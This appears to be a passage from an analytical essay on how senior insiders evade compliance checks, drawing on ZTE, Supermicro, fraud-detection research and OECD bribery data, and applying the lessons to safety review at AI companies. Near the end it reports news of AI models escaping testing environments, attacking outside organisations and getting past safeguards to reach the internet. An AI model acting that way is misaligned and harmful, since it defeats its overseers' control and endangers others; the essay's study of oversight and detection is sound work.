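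ZTE then misled the government about how it had dealt with the offenders. It had told the Commerce Department that it would dismiss four senior employees and discipline 35 others by reprimanding them or cutting their bonuses. When the department asked for supporting information in early 2018, ZTE admitted that, although it had dismissed the four, it had not disciplined the 35 as promised. In April the department banned American companies from supplying ZTE. To get the ban lifted, ZTE had to pay another $1 billion, replace its board and senior leadership, and accept a team of compliance coordinators chosen by the department, who would report to it for ten years.

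ZTE's top managers controlled the whole company, so the lawyers and accountants were probably the last people working for it who might have objected. Prosecutors describe a senior executive at Supermicro who had to get past colleagues who were doing their jobs. Compliance staff therefore have a better chance of stopping evasion in a case like Supermicro's, provided they can check what the executive tells them.

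### What the checkers could verify

The compliance team could see in Supermicro's order book how many servers the Southeast Asian company had bought and how fast its orders were growing, so it didn't need to ask Liaw. These figures were accurate, and apparently enough to prompt the holds and the audits.

To establish where the servers were, the compliance team needed evidence from the buyer and from colleagues who dealt with the buyer, the same people who were allegedly deceiving the team. The table sets out this problem in both cases. The Supermicro rows describe allegations, and the last column lists checks that might have worked, though they may not have been easy.

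| What the checkers needed to know | What they relied on | Who controlled that evidence | A more independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would use Supermicro's servers | Documents and messages naming the buyer | The defendants and the buyer | Signs of use, such as requests for technical support, confirmed with the operator of the data centre |
| Whether the buyer had room for them | Lease agreements | Chang and the buyer | A call to the landlord, using contact details found independently |
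| Whether the servers were still there | A warehouse inspection | The buyer, with Chang helping to manage access | A surprise visit by an inspector the team chose, who switches some machines on |
| Whether ZTE had stopped selling to Iran | ZTE's databases | ZTE's managers | Records held by suppliers and shippers |
| Whether ZTE had disciplined its staff | Letters from ZTE | ZTE's managers | Payroll records and interviews with the employees |

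Direct access to evidence is useful only if the person under suspicion can't alter it first. ZTE's accountants had access to the company's databases, but managers could have the data removed before the accountants looked, so the databases were no more reliable than the managers' word. Supermicro's auditors allegedly saw a warehouse full of equipment without learning where the servers actually were.

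The packing list exposed ZTE's Iranian business because it had reached a journalist and was beyond the control of ZTE's managers. In the Supermicro case, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the replicas, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The department did not say in its announcement who operated the cameras or what first drew investigators to the case. Supermicro says it learned of the indictment on the day prosecutors unsealed it. David Rybicki, a white-collar defence lawyer, told Gerut that the scheme was apparently one "that was not detected by the compliance function".

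He may be right that the team never discovered the full scheme, but it knew enough to stop some shipments, at least temporarily. It apparently had no way to keep them stopped until somebody had verified the answers. Pressure from a senior vice president might have been much less effective if only a person outside sales could lift a hold, and only after seeing evidence the compliance team had collected itself.

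### What a safety team can see for itself

A safety or security team at an AI company can check some claims without asking the project's leaders, because a model in training stays on computers that the company owns or rents, and those computers log their activity. This is one advantage over exporters, whose servers leave the building and may cross several borders.

One such claim is a research director's description of a large training run as a small efficiency experiment. Suppose the safety team can read the logs of the scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs. It can then estimate the run's total computation:

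*operations = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × running time*

If the run uses 100,000 chips, each averaging 40 percent of a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, it performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second. At that rate it reaches 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, in about 29 days, so no one could plausibly call it a small experiment.

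The calculation measures how much computing a run used, but not what the model learned. Brief further training can give an already powerful model a dangerous ability using a tiny fraction of the computing that the original training took, and the scheduler would show only a minor job. To judge such a run, reviewers need to know which model it started from, what data it used and what the researchers were trying to achieve.

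| Fact | Can the safety or security team see it directly? | What could still mislead the team |
|---|---|---|
| Size and length of a training run | Yes, in the scheduler's logs and the cloud provider's bills | A small run can still matter |
| Who opened or copied the model weights | Yes, in access records | An administrator may be able to edit the records |
| Whether the released model is the one reviewers tested | Yes, by comparing digital fingerprints of the two files | Developers often have good reasons to change a model after testing |
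| What data went into training | Partly, by taking samples | There is too much to read, so reviewers rely on the project's labels |
| How capable the model is at its best | Partly, through the team's own tests | The team may need the project's tools and know-how to get the best results |
| What the project is for | No, only from project staff or their documents | The description may be false |
| Whether researchers have already seen dangerous behaviour | No, unless the team can read their results and messages | Researchers may leave it out of the report |

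The third row matters because a substituted model would be the AI equivalent of a dummy server. Reviewers could test a weaker version in good faith and approve it, and the company could then release a stronger one. A digital fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. If the reviewers compute the fingerprint of the model they test, and a system outside the project's control blocks the release of any file with a different fingerprint, substitution becomes difficult. The company would still need a rule for how much a model can change before it must be retested, and a research director could exploit a generous rule.

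ZTE's cleaned databases are a reason for caution about the first two rows. A chief technology officer who can order an engineer to delete log entries has roughly as much power over the logs as ZTE's managers had over their records. It would help to copy every entry straight to a store that nobody in the research organisation can change, and to have internal audit administer that store. Companies that rent computers from a cloud provider have another safeguard, because the provider keeps its own usage records. A company that runs its own data centres would have to rely on cruder evidence, such as its electricity bills.

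Anthropic's plan to have AI systems search the records of all critical development work could help reviewers with the last two rows, because researchers' messages and results may contradict what a project leader has told the reviewers. But if a senior insider could keep a project's records from being collected, the AI would find nothing suspicious about it.

### Secrecy as a reason to refuse

A director who wants to keep reviewers out of a project can often justify it on security grounds. AI companies limit who knows about unreleased models because competitors and foreign governments would like to steal them, and Anthropic cited this kind of sensitivity when it narrowed the readership of its full Risk Reports. This secrecy also reduces the number of people who might notice that a project doesn't match its description.

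A company can ease the conflict by clearing a few reviewers for every project and letting them decide which records to open. The drawbacks are that each cleared reviewer could leak the information and that researchers lose time answering questions, most of which have innocent answers. But if project leaders decide what reviewers may see, the review can catch honest mistakes but will probably miss a competent liar.

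An AI company's secrets may also leave less evidence with outsiders. ZTE needed suppliers, shippers and customers, and the alleged Supermicro scheme needed a buyer, brokers, a logistics company and a warehouse. Any of these could have kept a document or talked to the authorities. If a research director hides the results of a dangerous-capability test and the company uses the model only internally, there may be no customer or shipper. The evidence would be the company's own logs and the memories of the researchers who ran the test.

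## How often senior misconduct is detected, and how late

The authorities eventually caught Siemens, Binance and ZTE, so these cases can't show how likely a senior insider is to escape.

When the number of detected cases rises, executives may be committing more crimes, or investigators may have become better at finding them. In the surveys that ACFE has run since 1996, for example, the share of frauds committed by owners and executives has risen from 12 to 16 percent. In a heading, ACFE writes that fraudsters "have moved up the org chart". That may be true, but companies may also have become more willing to investigate their leaders. The surveys also began including cases from outside the United States only in 2010, which could have changed the share.

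Separating these explanations requires an estimate of the detection likelihood, the probability that anyone ever discovers a violation.

### Estimating the frauds nobody found

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, start from a basic rule of probability:

*share of firms committing fraud = share committing fraud and caught ÷ probability that a firm committing fraud gets caught*

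If investigators catch 3 firms in every 100, and they catch one in three of the firms that commit fraud, then 9 firms in every 100 are committing fraud. Estimating the share caught is harder than counting the firms caught, because it requires a group of companies that investigators examined so closely that they found nearly all the fraud.

The collapse of Arthur Andersen created such a group. Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the United States and audited Enron, the energy company whose accounting scandal broke in October 2001. The scandal brought Andersen down, so its clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to examine the old accounts carefully. So did journalists looking for similar scandals, and short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls.

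Dyck and colleagues compared 353 large companies that Andersen had audited in 2001 with 2,404 that used other auditors. They counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody had expected Andersen to collapse, so its clients could not have improved their conduct in anticipation of the extra scrutiny that followed.

The calculation rests on two assumptions. Before the collapse, Andersen's clients must have been as likely as other companies to commit fraud. After it, every fraud at a former Andersen client must have come to light. If both hold, the rate of discovered fraud at former Andersen clients equals the true rate of fraud, while the rate at other companies equals the true rate multiplied by the normal detection likelihood. Dividing one by the other removes the unknown true rate:

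*detection likelihood = rate of discovered fraud at other companies ÷ rate of discovered fraud at former Andersen clients*

The researchers applied this to four measures of misconduct. The counts below follow from their published totals and ratios.

| Measure | Cases at 353 former Andersen clients | Cases at 2,404 other companies | Detection likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors exposed | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
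| Corrections to published accounts, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Securities fraud alleged in shareholder lawsuits | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| Accounting enforcement actions by the SEC | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

Their best estimate is 0.33, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. It combines only the first two measures, because a new auditor is likely to notice false accounts but not every kind of securities fraud. Shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's, for instance, for failing to disclose that some of its revenue came from price fixing, which an auditor could easily miss. Combining all four measures gives 0.38.

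### How far to trust the one-third figure

Dyck and colleagues compared Andersen's clients with other companies on eight measures of actual or suspected misconduct from 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were more dishonest. If they had been, as Andersen's reputation might suggest, the calculation would have made detection elsewhere look worse than it was. Earlier research had found more earnings manipulation among clients of Andersen's office in Houston, where Enron was based, so Dyck and colleagues also compared similar companies within Texas and again found no significant difference.

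They then repeated the comparison for frauds discovered between 2004 and 2006, when the special attention had faded, and the two groups no longer differed significantly. This makes it less likely that Andersen's clients were more prone to fraud. It also suggests that the earlier scrutiny exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden. If it had only exposed them sooner, there would have been fewer left to find among Andersen's former clients in the later period.

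The small number of cases is a more serious weakness, since auditors exposed only 21 of the frauds. When the researchers left out communications and transport companies, where Andersen had many clients, the detection likelihood for these frauds doubled to 0.59 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from certain detection. The estimate based on corrected accounts barely changed, at 0.36. It is therefore more robust, but a company can correct its accounts even when no one meant to deceive.

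The 0.33 estimate is an upper bound because it assumes that every fraud at a former Andersen client came to light, which is almost certainly too strong. One study estimates that a quarter of Andersen's clients kept the same audit partner, who had moved to a new firm and may have been reluctant to expose past mistakes. If the extra scrutiny exposed only 80 percent of the frauds at former Andersen clients, the true detection likelihood would be 0.33 × 0.8, or about 0.26. The estimate is also probably too high for normal times, because other companies faced more scrutiny than usual after Enron, which probably raised their discovery rate.

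In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4 percent of large American public companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33, the estimated likelihood of detection, implies that roughly 10 percent were committing fraud, detected or not, with an interval from 7 to 14 percent. The 3.4 percent comes from shareholder lawsuits that companies settled before a court could rule on intent, so the frauds are alleged. Using 0.47, the detection likelihood for that measure, would give about 7 percent. Dyck and colleagues prefer 0.33 because they think the new scrutiny missed many of the frauds behind such lawsuits.

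Other methods mostly give higher rates of fraud. Dyck and colleagues cite a survey of 169 finance chiefs whose answers implied that 18 percent of companies manage their earnings to misrepresent performance. Using a statistical model that covers a broader range of accounting manipulation, Zakolyukina estimates that 73 percent of chief executives manipulate their accounts and that the chance of detection is 6 percent.

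None of these estimates separates offenders by rank. But senior managers are responsible for a company's published accounts, so the Andersen estimate is probably closer to an executive's odds of being caught than to those of a clerk who steals cash. The estimate counts discovery by anyone, including auditors, regulators and reporters, so companies' own compliance functions must have exposed fewer than a third of these frauds. They may have quietly stopped others that would not appear in the data.

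### What fraud examiners found at each rank

ACFE's 2026 survey separates offenders by rank and reports how long detected frauds lasted, but it doesn't estimate undetected fraud.

| | Employees | Managers | Owners and executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 2,402 cases | 41% | 41% | 16% |
| Median loss | $50,000 | $125,000 | $475,000 |
| Median time before detection | 8 months | 14 months | 23 months |
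| Employer dismissed the offender | 75% | 68% | 52% |
| Offender received no internal punishment | 2% | 2% | 12% |

Frauds by owners and executives lasted nearly three times as long as those by ordinary employees and cost more than three times as much per month, about $20,700 compared with $6,300. Slower detection therefore contributes almost as much to the difference in losses as the larger sums executives control.

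ACFE also asked investigators to name the main weakness that had allowed each fraud. In cases involving owners and executives, they named missing controls 28 percent of the time, someone overriding controls 20 percent, and a poor tone at the top 20 percent. Tone at the top means what leaders signal by what they do, reward and tolerate. Override was about equally common at every rank, perhaps because a junior employee's fraud can also depend on a manager who waives a check. The executives' cases differed mainly in poor tone, which investigators named in only 7 percent of all cases. Some of that difference may be hindsight, because investigators who have just found fraud by a chief executive are likely to judge the tone at the top as poor.

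Tips exposed 43 percent of all the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Internal audit found 15 percent and reviews by managers found 13 percent. ACFE doesn't break these figures down by the perpetrator's rank, but reviews by managers are presumably less effective when the perpetrator supervises the reviewers.

Frauds that companies found through surveillance or monitoring had lasted a median of 6 months, compared with 24 months for those they learned of from the police. ACFE takes this as evidence for active detection. It may be right, but monitoring probably tends to catch simpler frauds, and the police may hear mainly about large schemes that other methods had already missed.

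Each survey respondent described the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The investigation had to be complete, and the respondent had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. Selecting the largest case probably inflates the losses and may inflate the share of executives among the perpetrators. But companies may be slower to investigate executives, which would reduce that share.

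The median of 23 months also covers only executives who were eventually caught. A third of all the frauds in the survey ended within six months and 5 percent lasted more than five years, but the survey doesn't include frauds that are still running. If the one-third detection rate applied here too, the typical fraud would never be detected.

The survey also covers only offences against the employer. For offences that benefit the company, the best figures on discovery come from foreign bribery.

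### How foreign bribery comes to light

Neither side of a bribe has a reason to report it, and there is seldom an obvious victim to complain. Even so, 31 percent of the 427 cases the OECD examined in 2014 came to the authorities' attention because a defendant, either a company or an individual, reported the bribery. Police and other law enforcement agencies uncovered 13 percent, and another 13 percent emerged when countries helped each other with investigations. Media reports led to 5 percent, and whistleblowers who went directly to the authorities led to 2 percent. The source of the remaining cases was mostly unknown.

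The OECD's *The Detection of Foreign Bribery* (2017) gives a lower figure for self-reporting, 22 percent, but it groups everyone involved in the same bribery into one scheme instead of counting them as separate cases. In the 2014 report, 263 is the number of individuals punished, but in the 2017 study it is the number of schemes. The 2017 study also had no information on the source of detection for 55 percent of its schemes.

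The OECD has published three different figures for the share of self-reporting companies that learned of the bribery through internal audit. One is in *Trust and corporate liability* (2019), a chapter on how the law encourages companies to cooperate.

| OECD publication | Share found by internal audit | What the share is a percentage of | Approximate number | Source unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
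| 2014 report | 31% | 137 self-reported cases, counting each defendant | 42 | 16% |
| 2017 study | 22% | 59 self-reported schemes | 13 | 52% |
| 2019 chapter | 24% | The same schemes, citing the 2017 study | 14 | Not given |

The difference between 22 and 24 percent is trivial because it amounts to a single scheme. The drop from 31 to 22 percent probably doesn't mean that internal audit became less effective. The 2014 study could count an audit that exposed one company and five of its employees six times, while the 2017 study would count it only once. The origin of a self-report was also unknown far more often in the 2017 study. Among self-reports with a known origin, internal audit's share was about 37 percent in 2014 and 46 percent in 2017.

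Neither figure means that internal audit finds nearly half of all bribery. Internal audit is known to have found 13 of the 263 schemes in the 2017 study, or 5 percent. Its share of discovered schemes could be higher, since auditors may have found some of those whose origin is unknown. But the study covers only schemes that somebody discovered and a country punished.

The 2019 chapter contains a similar error about self-reporting. It describes self-reports as almost a quarter of punished cases "with known detection sources", but in the 2017 figures they are almost a quarter of all schemes and about half of those with a known source.

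Whistleblowers seem to matter much less in the OECD's figures than in ACFE's survey, where tips exposed 43 percent of frauds, but much of the difference comes from what each organisation measures. ACFE asks how an employer learned of a fraud, while the OECD's 2 percent covers only people who went straight to the authorities. In the 2014 report, whistleblowers alerted 17 percent of the companies that later confessed. In the 2017 study the figure was 5 percent, and about half the origins were again unknown.

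Counting only punished cases may also understate how much bribery whistleblowers reveal. In a sample of 65 cases in the OECD's 2019 chapter, all nine that began with a company's own report ended in a sanction, compared with 20 percent of those that began with a whistleblower. A company that reports itself usually hands over the evidence, while an employee may know only part of what happened.

Buyers were the other main source of discovery in the 2014 report. In 28 percent of self-reported cases, the bribery was discovered when one company examined another in a merger or acquisition. In the 2017 study the figure was only 7 percent. The buyer's accountants and lawyers don't work for the executives whose conduct they examine, and the buyer could lose a lot of money if they miss something.

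A chief executive who approved a bribe has good reason to hide the audit that found it. Self-reports therefore probably overrepresent companies whose current leaders were innocent, had recently arrived or expected outsiders to find out anyway.

### Years between the offence and the penalty

In a Norwegian case the OECD describes, a shipping company paid bribes in Bahrain in 2003 and 2004, with the involvement of its managers at the time, to win a contract to carry a raw material for aluminium. People in the company knew of suspicions about its middleman by February 2008, but the company didn't start an internal investigation until 2010, after the customer questioned the relationship. The company then reported itself, and the Norwegian authorities fined it in May 2014.

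Roughly four years passed before anyone inside the company suspected misconduct, two more before anyone acted on the suspicion, and almost four more before the state imposed a penalty. Better monitoring might have shortened the first delay, but it would not have fixed the second, because people already suspected misconduct and did not investigate.

In the 42 of these cases that ended in 2013, the OECD found that an average of 7.3 years passed between the last criminal act and the sanction. That period includes the investigation and any trial or appeal, so the bribery came to light sooner. But an executive deciding whether to pay a bribe could reasonably expect any punishment to be years away.

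### What carries over to AI companies

No one has a comparable estimate for AI companies, and the one-third figure shouldn't be applied to them. Many outsiders have reasons to look for accounting fraud: short sellers profit from exposing it, shareholders' lawyers earn fees by suing over it, and auditors risk their reputations by missing it. Few people outside an AI company have either the access or the financial incentive to find a dangerous-capability result that a research director has hidden. A cash shortage also tends to expose false accounts, while a test result can stay hidden indefinitely. The chance of discovering this kind of concealment may well be less than one in three.

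Copying model weights could be easier to detect, provided the insider can't disable or edit the access logs. A company therefore needs a separate estimate for each kind of violation. It would learn little about how often research leaders mislead safety reviewers from an excellent record of catching unauthorised downloads.

The difference between ranks seems more likely to carry over to AI companies. Executives' frauds last longer in ACFE's data, plausibly because fewer people examine executives' work and those people have more to lose by questioning it. Both are true of an AI company where safety reviewers answer to the chief executive. Detection could take even longer if an AI executive evades a rule for the company's benefit, because there would be no missing money for anyone to notice.

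An AI company could estimate its own detection likelihood by using the logic of the Andersen experiment. It would examine a random sample of projects unusually thoroughly and compare the results with those of ordinary review. Suppose ordinary review finds serious violations in 3 of 150 projects, or 2 percent, and the thorough examination finds them in 3 of 50, or 6 percent. Ordinary review then catches at most about a third of violations. Because the sample is random, the two groups should differ only by chance, whereas Dyck and colleagues had to argue that their groups were comparable.

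Such small numbers would make the result very uncertain. If the examiners had found two violations instead of three, the estimate would rise from a third to a half. To reduce this uncertainty, the company could pool several years of results, or several companies could pool theirs. The examiners would also need to be independent of the chief executive, who should not choose the projects or know in advance which ones will be examined. Otherwise the exercise would not measure how well the company catches its most senior people.

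An ordinary executive fraud costs the employer more each month it goes undetected. At the median rate of loss in ACFE's survey, discovering it after 8 months instead of 23 would save about $310,000. A skipped safety test on a model that runs only on the company's own servers is somewhat similar. The company can still withdraw the model when it finds out, although it can't undo what users did with it in the meantime. After 23 months, it would probably have already replaced the model, perhaps with successors that the untested model had helped to build.

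Nobody can recall stolen or published weights, so discovering a theft after 8 months instead of 23 would do little more than help prosecutors and warn other companies. Security staff would have a chance of stopping the transfer only if it were detected within minutes or hours, while the file was still moving.

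## Tone at the top and what it does to controls

Investigators in ACFE's latest survey named a poor tone at the top as the main weakness in a fifth of the frauds by owners and executives, but they made that judgment after finding the fraud. Tone at the top is useful as a warning only if someone can check it while the company still looks healthy.

The most practical test of tone at the top is what leaders do when a rule conflicts with their interests. Honest and dishonest chief executives both give speeches about integrity, since these require no sacrifice, but a dishonest one would rarely give up a month's lead over a competitor because a safety review is unfinished. An observer can list the occasions when a rule stood in the way of revenue, a launch date or a leader's own convenience, and record what the leader chose each time.

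Division heads at Siemens did not treat the finance chief's anti-corruption speech as binding, but the company's new restrictions on bank accounts apparently closed off one way of paying bribes.

### How a leader's attitude reaches the controls

Leaders affect controls mostly through ordinary decisions about people, money and time. For example, a safety reviewer at an AI company might delay a launch by two weeks to repeat a test. If the chief executive never criticises the reviewer, but the next promotion goes to the product manager who complained loudest about the delay, every other reviewer has a reason to hesitate before holding up a launch, even though nobody has ordered them not to.

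**Budgets** weaken controls more slowly. If the testing team grows by a tenth while the number of models it must test doubles, the team has a little over half as much time for each model as before. The safety framework still requires the same tests, and the team still runs them, but less thoroughly.

Deadlines can weaken controls within a week. When executives fix the launch date before testing begins, a reviewer who reports a bad result is in effect asking for a delay, and has to justify it to people who have already told customers the date. A reviewer with four days for ten days' work will drop something, probably the open-ended probing that no checklist requires.

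How a leader responds to bad news determines how much of it they hear next time. Siemens' compliance chief cut a prosecutor's harshest remark from his talk to the audit committee, and the court papers don't suggest that anyone told him to. An executive who reacts to warnings with irritation will probably hear fewer of them and may sincerely conclude that things have improved.

Most employees see only a few of their leaders' decisions, so they infer a lot from each one and act on those guesses. A manager who believes the chief executive cares only about the deadline may skip a check without asking, and the chief executive can later say truthfully that they never ordered it.

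All of this helps a senior insider who does intend to evade a rule. An insider who orders a subordinate to break a rule normally risks the subordinate refusing or reporting the order. If staff have learned that deadlines usually override reviews, an improper order sounds ordinary to them, and they are less likely to do either.

### What researchers have found about leaders

Culture is hard to measure, so researchers have tried odd proxies for it. *Weak Corporate Culture Creates Risk of Inaccurate Financial Reporting* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) lists executives' use of personal pronouns, the size of their signatures and their ownership of luxury goods.

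Davidson, Dey and Smith (2015), in *Executives' “off-the-job” behavior, corporate culture, and financial reporting risk*, compared the private conduct of top executives at companies that had committed accounting fraud with that of top executives at similar companies that had not. They searched for legal infractions, from traffic offences to drug charges, and for expensive houses, cars and boats.

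Chief executives and finance chiefs with a legal record were more likely to commit fraud, but those with expensive tastes were not. At companies run by free-spending chief executives, however, other insiders were more likely to commit fraud and unintentional reporting errors were more common. Both risks grew during the chief executive's time in office.

The second result is better evidence about tone, because the people committing the fraud were not the extravagant chief executives themselves. Davidson and colleagues also found that board monitoring was more likely to decline under these chief executives, and that share-based incentives to misreport were more likely to grow. But companies don't choose their chief executives at random. A board that doesn't mind a candidate's extravagance or criminal record may be equally relaxed about the accounts, so its carelessness could explain both the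 appointment and the fraud.

Biggerstaff, Cicero and Puckett come closer to showing cause in *Suspect CEOs, unethical culture, and corporate misbehavior* (2015). They studied chief executives who had profited from backdated share options. Backdating means recording an option as granted on an earlier day when the share price was low, which makes the option more valuable than it appears. Companies run by these executives were more likely to fraudulently overstate their profits. The link was strongest for chief executives hired from outside, and misconduct increased after they arrived.

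That timing suggests that the leader changed the company, but it doesn't prove it, because a board that wants better results by any means might hire someone willing to produce them. Backdating also usually needs help from the people who handle the paperwork, so it may partly reflect controls that were already weak.

*Why do CFOs become involved in material accounting manipulations?* (2011), by Feng, Ge, Luo and Shevlin, examines whether finance chiefs manipulate accounts for money or because the chief executive insists. Finance chiefs at manipulating companies stood to gain about as much from a higher share price as those at similar honest companies, which suggests that money was not their motive. They also faced heavy legal penalties when regulators caught them. The chief executives of the manipulating companies stood to gain more from a higher share price than their counterparts did, and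 had more power over their companies.

Feng and colleagues conclude that finance chiefs mostly give in to pressure from their bosses. Their evidence is indirect, because nobody observed the conversations, and a finance chief might also go along to keep a well-paid job. The enforcement documents also support their conclusion, but finance chiefs under investigation have every reason to blame their bosses. If the conclusion is right, changing who can dismiss a company's head of safety would do more good than changing how the company pays them.

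Companies' stated values seem to matter very little. For *The Value of Corporate Culture* (2015), Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales read the websites of the large American companies in the S&P 500. Eighty-five percent had a section on culture, and integrity was among the most popular values. Advertising a value had no apparent relation to performance. They then used surveys asking employees whether managers' actions matched their words and whether managers were honest and ethical. A rise of one standard deviation in these ratings went with a rise of 0.19 standard deviations in Tobin's Q, a measure of a company's market value relative to the value of its assets.

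This is a modest association with commercial success, and the study did not measure misconduct. Success may also improve the ratings, since employees think better of managers when the company is doing well and bonuses are high. The companies in the surveys had applied for recognition as good employers, so the worst employers were probably missing. Still, the contrast between the two measures is useful for judging AI companies. Their published principles are the easiest thing for outsiders to read, but an anonymous survey of safety staff would probably reveal more.

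### How honest people come to break rules

Pressure from above only partly explains why decent employees go along with violations, often without feeling that they have done anything wrong. Donald Langevoort, a law professor at Georgetown University, has studied this question for much of his career, notably in *Organized Illusions* (1997) and *Cultures of Compliance* (2017).

In his account, rationalisation usually starts with an ambiguous rule or fact. People who would benefit from one reading find the arguments for it more persuasive, without noticing the bias. Their colleagues have the same interest and agree with them, which feels like confirmation. They may also tell each other, for example, that the regulator doesn't understand the business or that every competitor ignores the rule. Once the group has accepted a small departure, it judges the next one against that departure rather than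 against the rule.

At an AI company, a tester might find that a model gives dangerous help in one of five trials. The tester's manager notes that the successful trial used an unusual prompt. The head of research summarises the result as a possible weakness under artificial conditions, and the chief executive hears that testing found no major problems. Each person has softened the message slightly and could defend the wording, but the chief executive then signs a false statement, believing it to be true.

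Langevoort adds that these illusions can be good for business. Optimism motivates staff and impresses investors, so confident companies may grow faster than realistic ones, and confident people may be more likely to get promoted. If so, competition won't reliably eliminate self-deception, at least until something goes badly wrong.

Controls that rely on the threat of punishment have little effect on people who don't think they are breaking a rule. More surveillance may not help much either. Langevoort warns that employees can take heavy monitoring as a sign that the company expects them to cheat, which may weaken their own sense of responsibility. Precise rules leave less room for rationalisation. For example, a rule that a model fails if it gives dangerous help in any trial is harder to explain away than a rule that the risk must be "acceptable", though it will also stop some harmless models.

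Langevoort's theory fits people who drift into a violation better than it fits an executive who plans one. But such an executive needs helpers, and finds them among people who rationalise what they are doing.

### Does culture predict anything?

After almost every corporate scandal, someone blames the company's culture. This explanation is hard to refute because investigators can find warning signs at any large company once they know where to look. Before the scandal, journalists and investors may have admired the company for its speed and ambition.

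Even a real statistical link between poor culture and fraud would be a weak guide to individual companies. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies are committing fraud, in line with Dyck and colleagues' estimate of 10 percent, and a survey rates 200 of them as having a poor culture. If fraud is twice as common among those 200 companies as among the other 800, about 33 of the 200 are committing it. The poor-culture group would then include about 167 innocent companies and leave out about 67 of the 100 guilty ones.

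The complaint is therefore fair when people judge a single company by its culture. It is less convincing against the research, because executives' legal records and employees' ratings are available before any fraud comes to light. A company could use them to decide where to send its auditors first, and a sign that only doubles the odds of fraud would still be useful for that.

### The security warnings at OpenAI

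The best-documented recent case at an AI company is OpenAI's. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees emailed top executives months before the company's models broke out of their testing environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations. They worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carries part of the same report, the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security protocols.

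A fuller Chinese account of the report, 凤凰网科技's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), adds that staff had raised similar concerns for months and felt the company ignored them or acted too slowly. Employees said OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved.

Outsiders had similar trouble. Researchers at the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI in July that they had found a way into its systems. Stuckey disparaged the lengths they had gone to but later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

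OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every security report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and promptly acts on flaws that outside researchers find. He acknowledged that the company needed to improve its security faster and said it had slowed some development work.

The emails are good evidence of pressure and priorities, but they don't show an intent to evade. The executives gave their reason openly and in writing, and nobody has reported that they hid the tests or misled a reviewer. It is unclear whether any company rule required the monitoring the employees wanted, or whether that monitoring would have prevented the attack. The executives answered the employees' warning and decided that the schedule mattered more, although the headline says OpenAI ignored the employees.

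Hindsight makes that decision look worse. Reporters knew about the attack and looked for people who had seen it coming, and a company of OpenAI's size must receive many warnings that come to nothing. The fairer way to judge its leaders is to look at several occasions when safety had a price:

| When in 2026 | What caution would cost | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Months before the July attack | Time before scheduled releases | Told the two employees that testing had to move quickly |
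| August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models, and a longer delay to its largest run | Paused the work |
| Late September | Training time for its most advanced models | Paused training after a model got past new safeguards and reached the internet |
| 28 September | The launch of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled it after researchers raised safety concerns |

OpenAI's leaders made large sacrifices three times, which is evidence against the idea that they never put safety first. But all three decisions came after the attack had embarrassed the company, so the leaders may have learned from it or may have been responding to the publicity. Their response to a request for caution that threatens a launch, when nobody outside the company is watching, would be a better test of whether they put safety first.

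Complaints about OpenAI's priorities long predate the attack, so critics can't have invented them afterwards. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who say staff raised security concerns before the company launched ChatGPT in 2022. When Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the control of advanced AI, left in 2024, he wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2025) reported. But Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed similar escapes by their own models, according to 凤凰网科技, so OpenAI's culture can't be the whole explanation unless its competitors share it.

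### David Robinson's resignation

On 3 October 2026, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced in an essay in *The Atlantic* that he had resigned after three and a half years at the company. According to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), he had led the drafting of its current safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches. He thought the underlying problem was the company's culture rather than its rules.

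Robinson calls his colleagues smart and hard-working people who try to make good choices, but says the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). This is close to what Langevoort would predict, since an organisation can produce a bad outcome without anyone wanting it.

Robinson's main argument is about OpenAI's habit of releasing systems, watching for problems and then strengthening the safeguards. In a passage that appears in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he writes that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. The argument doesn't depend on anyone's character. Trial and error works well when each error is small enough to fix, and Robinson claims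 that the errors are ceasing to be that small.

OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

Some readers were sceptical of Robinson too, and suggested that people who leave AI companies for reasons of conscience should first disclose how much money they made there. His wealth may explain why he could afford to speak, but it doesn't affect whether he is right. He left within days of reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for what Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026) describes as a "breach of trust", though Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch's article on his resignation did not report any connection.

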